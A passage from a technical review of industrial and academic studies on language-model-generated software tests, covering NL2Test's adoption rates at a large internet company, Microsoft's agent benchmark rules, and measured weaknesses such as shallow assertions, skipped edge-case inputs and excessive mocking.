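These scores probably understate how well the suites would catch ordinary bugs. The researchers refined the mutants so that few tests would catch them, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. A suite can therefore miss a mutant by omitting one unusual case, while a real bug often breaks several things at once. The specifications and tests also follow the reference program's behaviour, including any bugs.

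### Filters and acceptance at other companies

*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes NL2Test, a tool at a large internet company. Some of the researchers work at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. NL2Test writes tests that send requests to running services and check the responses, so its results come from a similar situation, not from Meta's filters.

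An engineer describes a scenario, such as adding a hashtag to a list of favourites, and records the network traffic while carrying it out. Fixed rules remove irrelevant requests, such as those for images or logging. A language model then matches each step of the scenario to a request and proposes assertions about the responses.

Further rules check every proposed assertion against the recorded response. If an assertion refers to a field that doesn't exist, the tool corrects the reference when exactly one field has a matching name, and otherwise drops the assertion. The tool also avoids assertions about timestamps and other values that change on every run. TestGen-LLM and ACH discard a whole test when it fails a filter, but NL2Test can remove one bad assertion and keep the rest. You et al. chose this design partly because engineers preferred a runnable rough draft to a more accurate process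 that stopped halfway.

Some generated tests check too little. In a trial on 51 scenarios, NL2Test exactly matched the engineers' tests in 42 and produced a usable draft in another eight. Six of those eight drafts had missing or incorrect assertions. In one scenario, a user searched for the game Dota 2. The generated test checked that the search returned something, while the engineers' test also checked that the title contained the game's name.

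Between March and December 2025, engineers adopted 2,730 of the 3,196 tests that NL2Test generated, or 85.4%. This rate covers every generated test, so it is more comparable to TestGen-LLM's 58% of submitted diffs than to its 73% headline figure. The comparison still favours NL2Test, because an engineer had asked for each test and described what it should do. The researchers take the high rate as a sign that most tests needed little editing, but they don't report how many edits engineers made.

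Adoption varied widely between parts of the company. Two business lines adopted only 55.6% and 50.0% of their tests, mainly because their content changed too quickly for stable assertions, and engineers had to rewrite the checks by hand. Two others adopted 30.8% and 0%. Their services used unusual protocols, and the tool couldn't separate the relevant requests from the rest. Several teams said adopted tests later exposed real regressions, though the paper gives no count.

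Microsoft (2026) published rules closer to TestGen-LLM's for judging an agent that writes unit tests. A task succeeds if the code builds, all tests pass, and the agent has added at least one test without removing any. The agent succeeded on 79 of 89 tasks with vague instructions, compared with 59 for the standard GitHub Copilot using the same model. The two tied when the instructions were detailed. The rules don't require added coverage, so a new test containing only `assert True` would satisfy them. The benchmark also doesn't show whether engineers would accept the tests.

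Smaller industrial studies report favourable opinions with similar reservations. *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (Ferreira, 2025) reports that users at a partner company considered generated test scenarios helpful 95% of the time. The scenarios described how a web application should behave for its users, and calling one helpful is a weaker endorsement than adding a test to the code base. *Tracking the Moving Target* (2025) describes a company that reconsidered its position on adopting language models after they had improved greatly by December 2024, although they were still worse than human experts at deciding what to test.

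### Assertions, inputs and mocks

In a later study of 391 open-source Java projects, Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved coding agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them. Within the same project, the odds that an added test contained a check were 1.71 times as high when an agent had taken part. This is evidence that models omit checks less often than TestGen-LLM's tests without assertions might suggest. The study covers only merged changes, so it leaves out tests that reviewers rejected.

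A test's assertions can miss wrong results. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* altered the results of Java functions and measured how often the assertions in passing tests detected the change. They detected about 90% of changes to true-or-false results. When a function returned an object with default values instead of the right contents, they detected only 33% of the changes, often because the test checked little more than whether the function had returned an object.

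The tests also often left out unusual inputs. They used null (a missing value) in 35% of the cases where it was relevant, and a negative number in 24%. A coverage filter can miss such gaps. For example, if a function has a special rule for text that is null or empty, one test with empty text and another with ordinary text cover both outcomes of the rule without trying null.

Feedback from surviving mutants filled some of these gaps. When GPT-5.4 planned its tests before writing them, it covered 43% of the relevant negative inputs, and one round of this feedback raised that to 62%. The experiment didn't use ACH, but the result supports ACH's approach of showing the model a fault that the existing tests miss.

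Mocks are harder to judge because many unit tests need them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved code changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers identified mocks by names such as "mock" and "stub", so they did not measure whether each mock was necessary.

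*LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) examined CoverUp's output for 168 pieces of uncovered code and classified 23.8% of the results as invalid. Some tests replaced so much of the surrounding software with mocks that they checked little real behaviour. Others targeted code with nothing to test, such as Python's `pass` statement, which does nothing yet counts as new line coverage the first time it runs.
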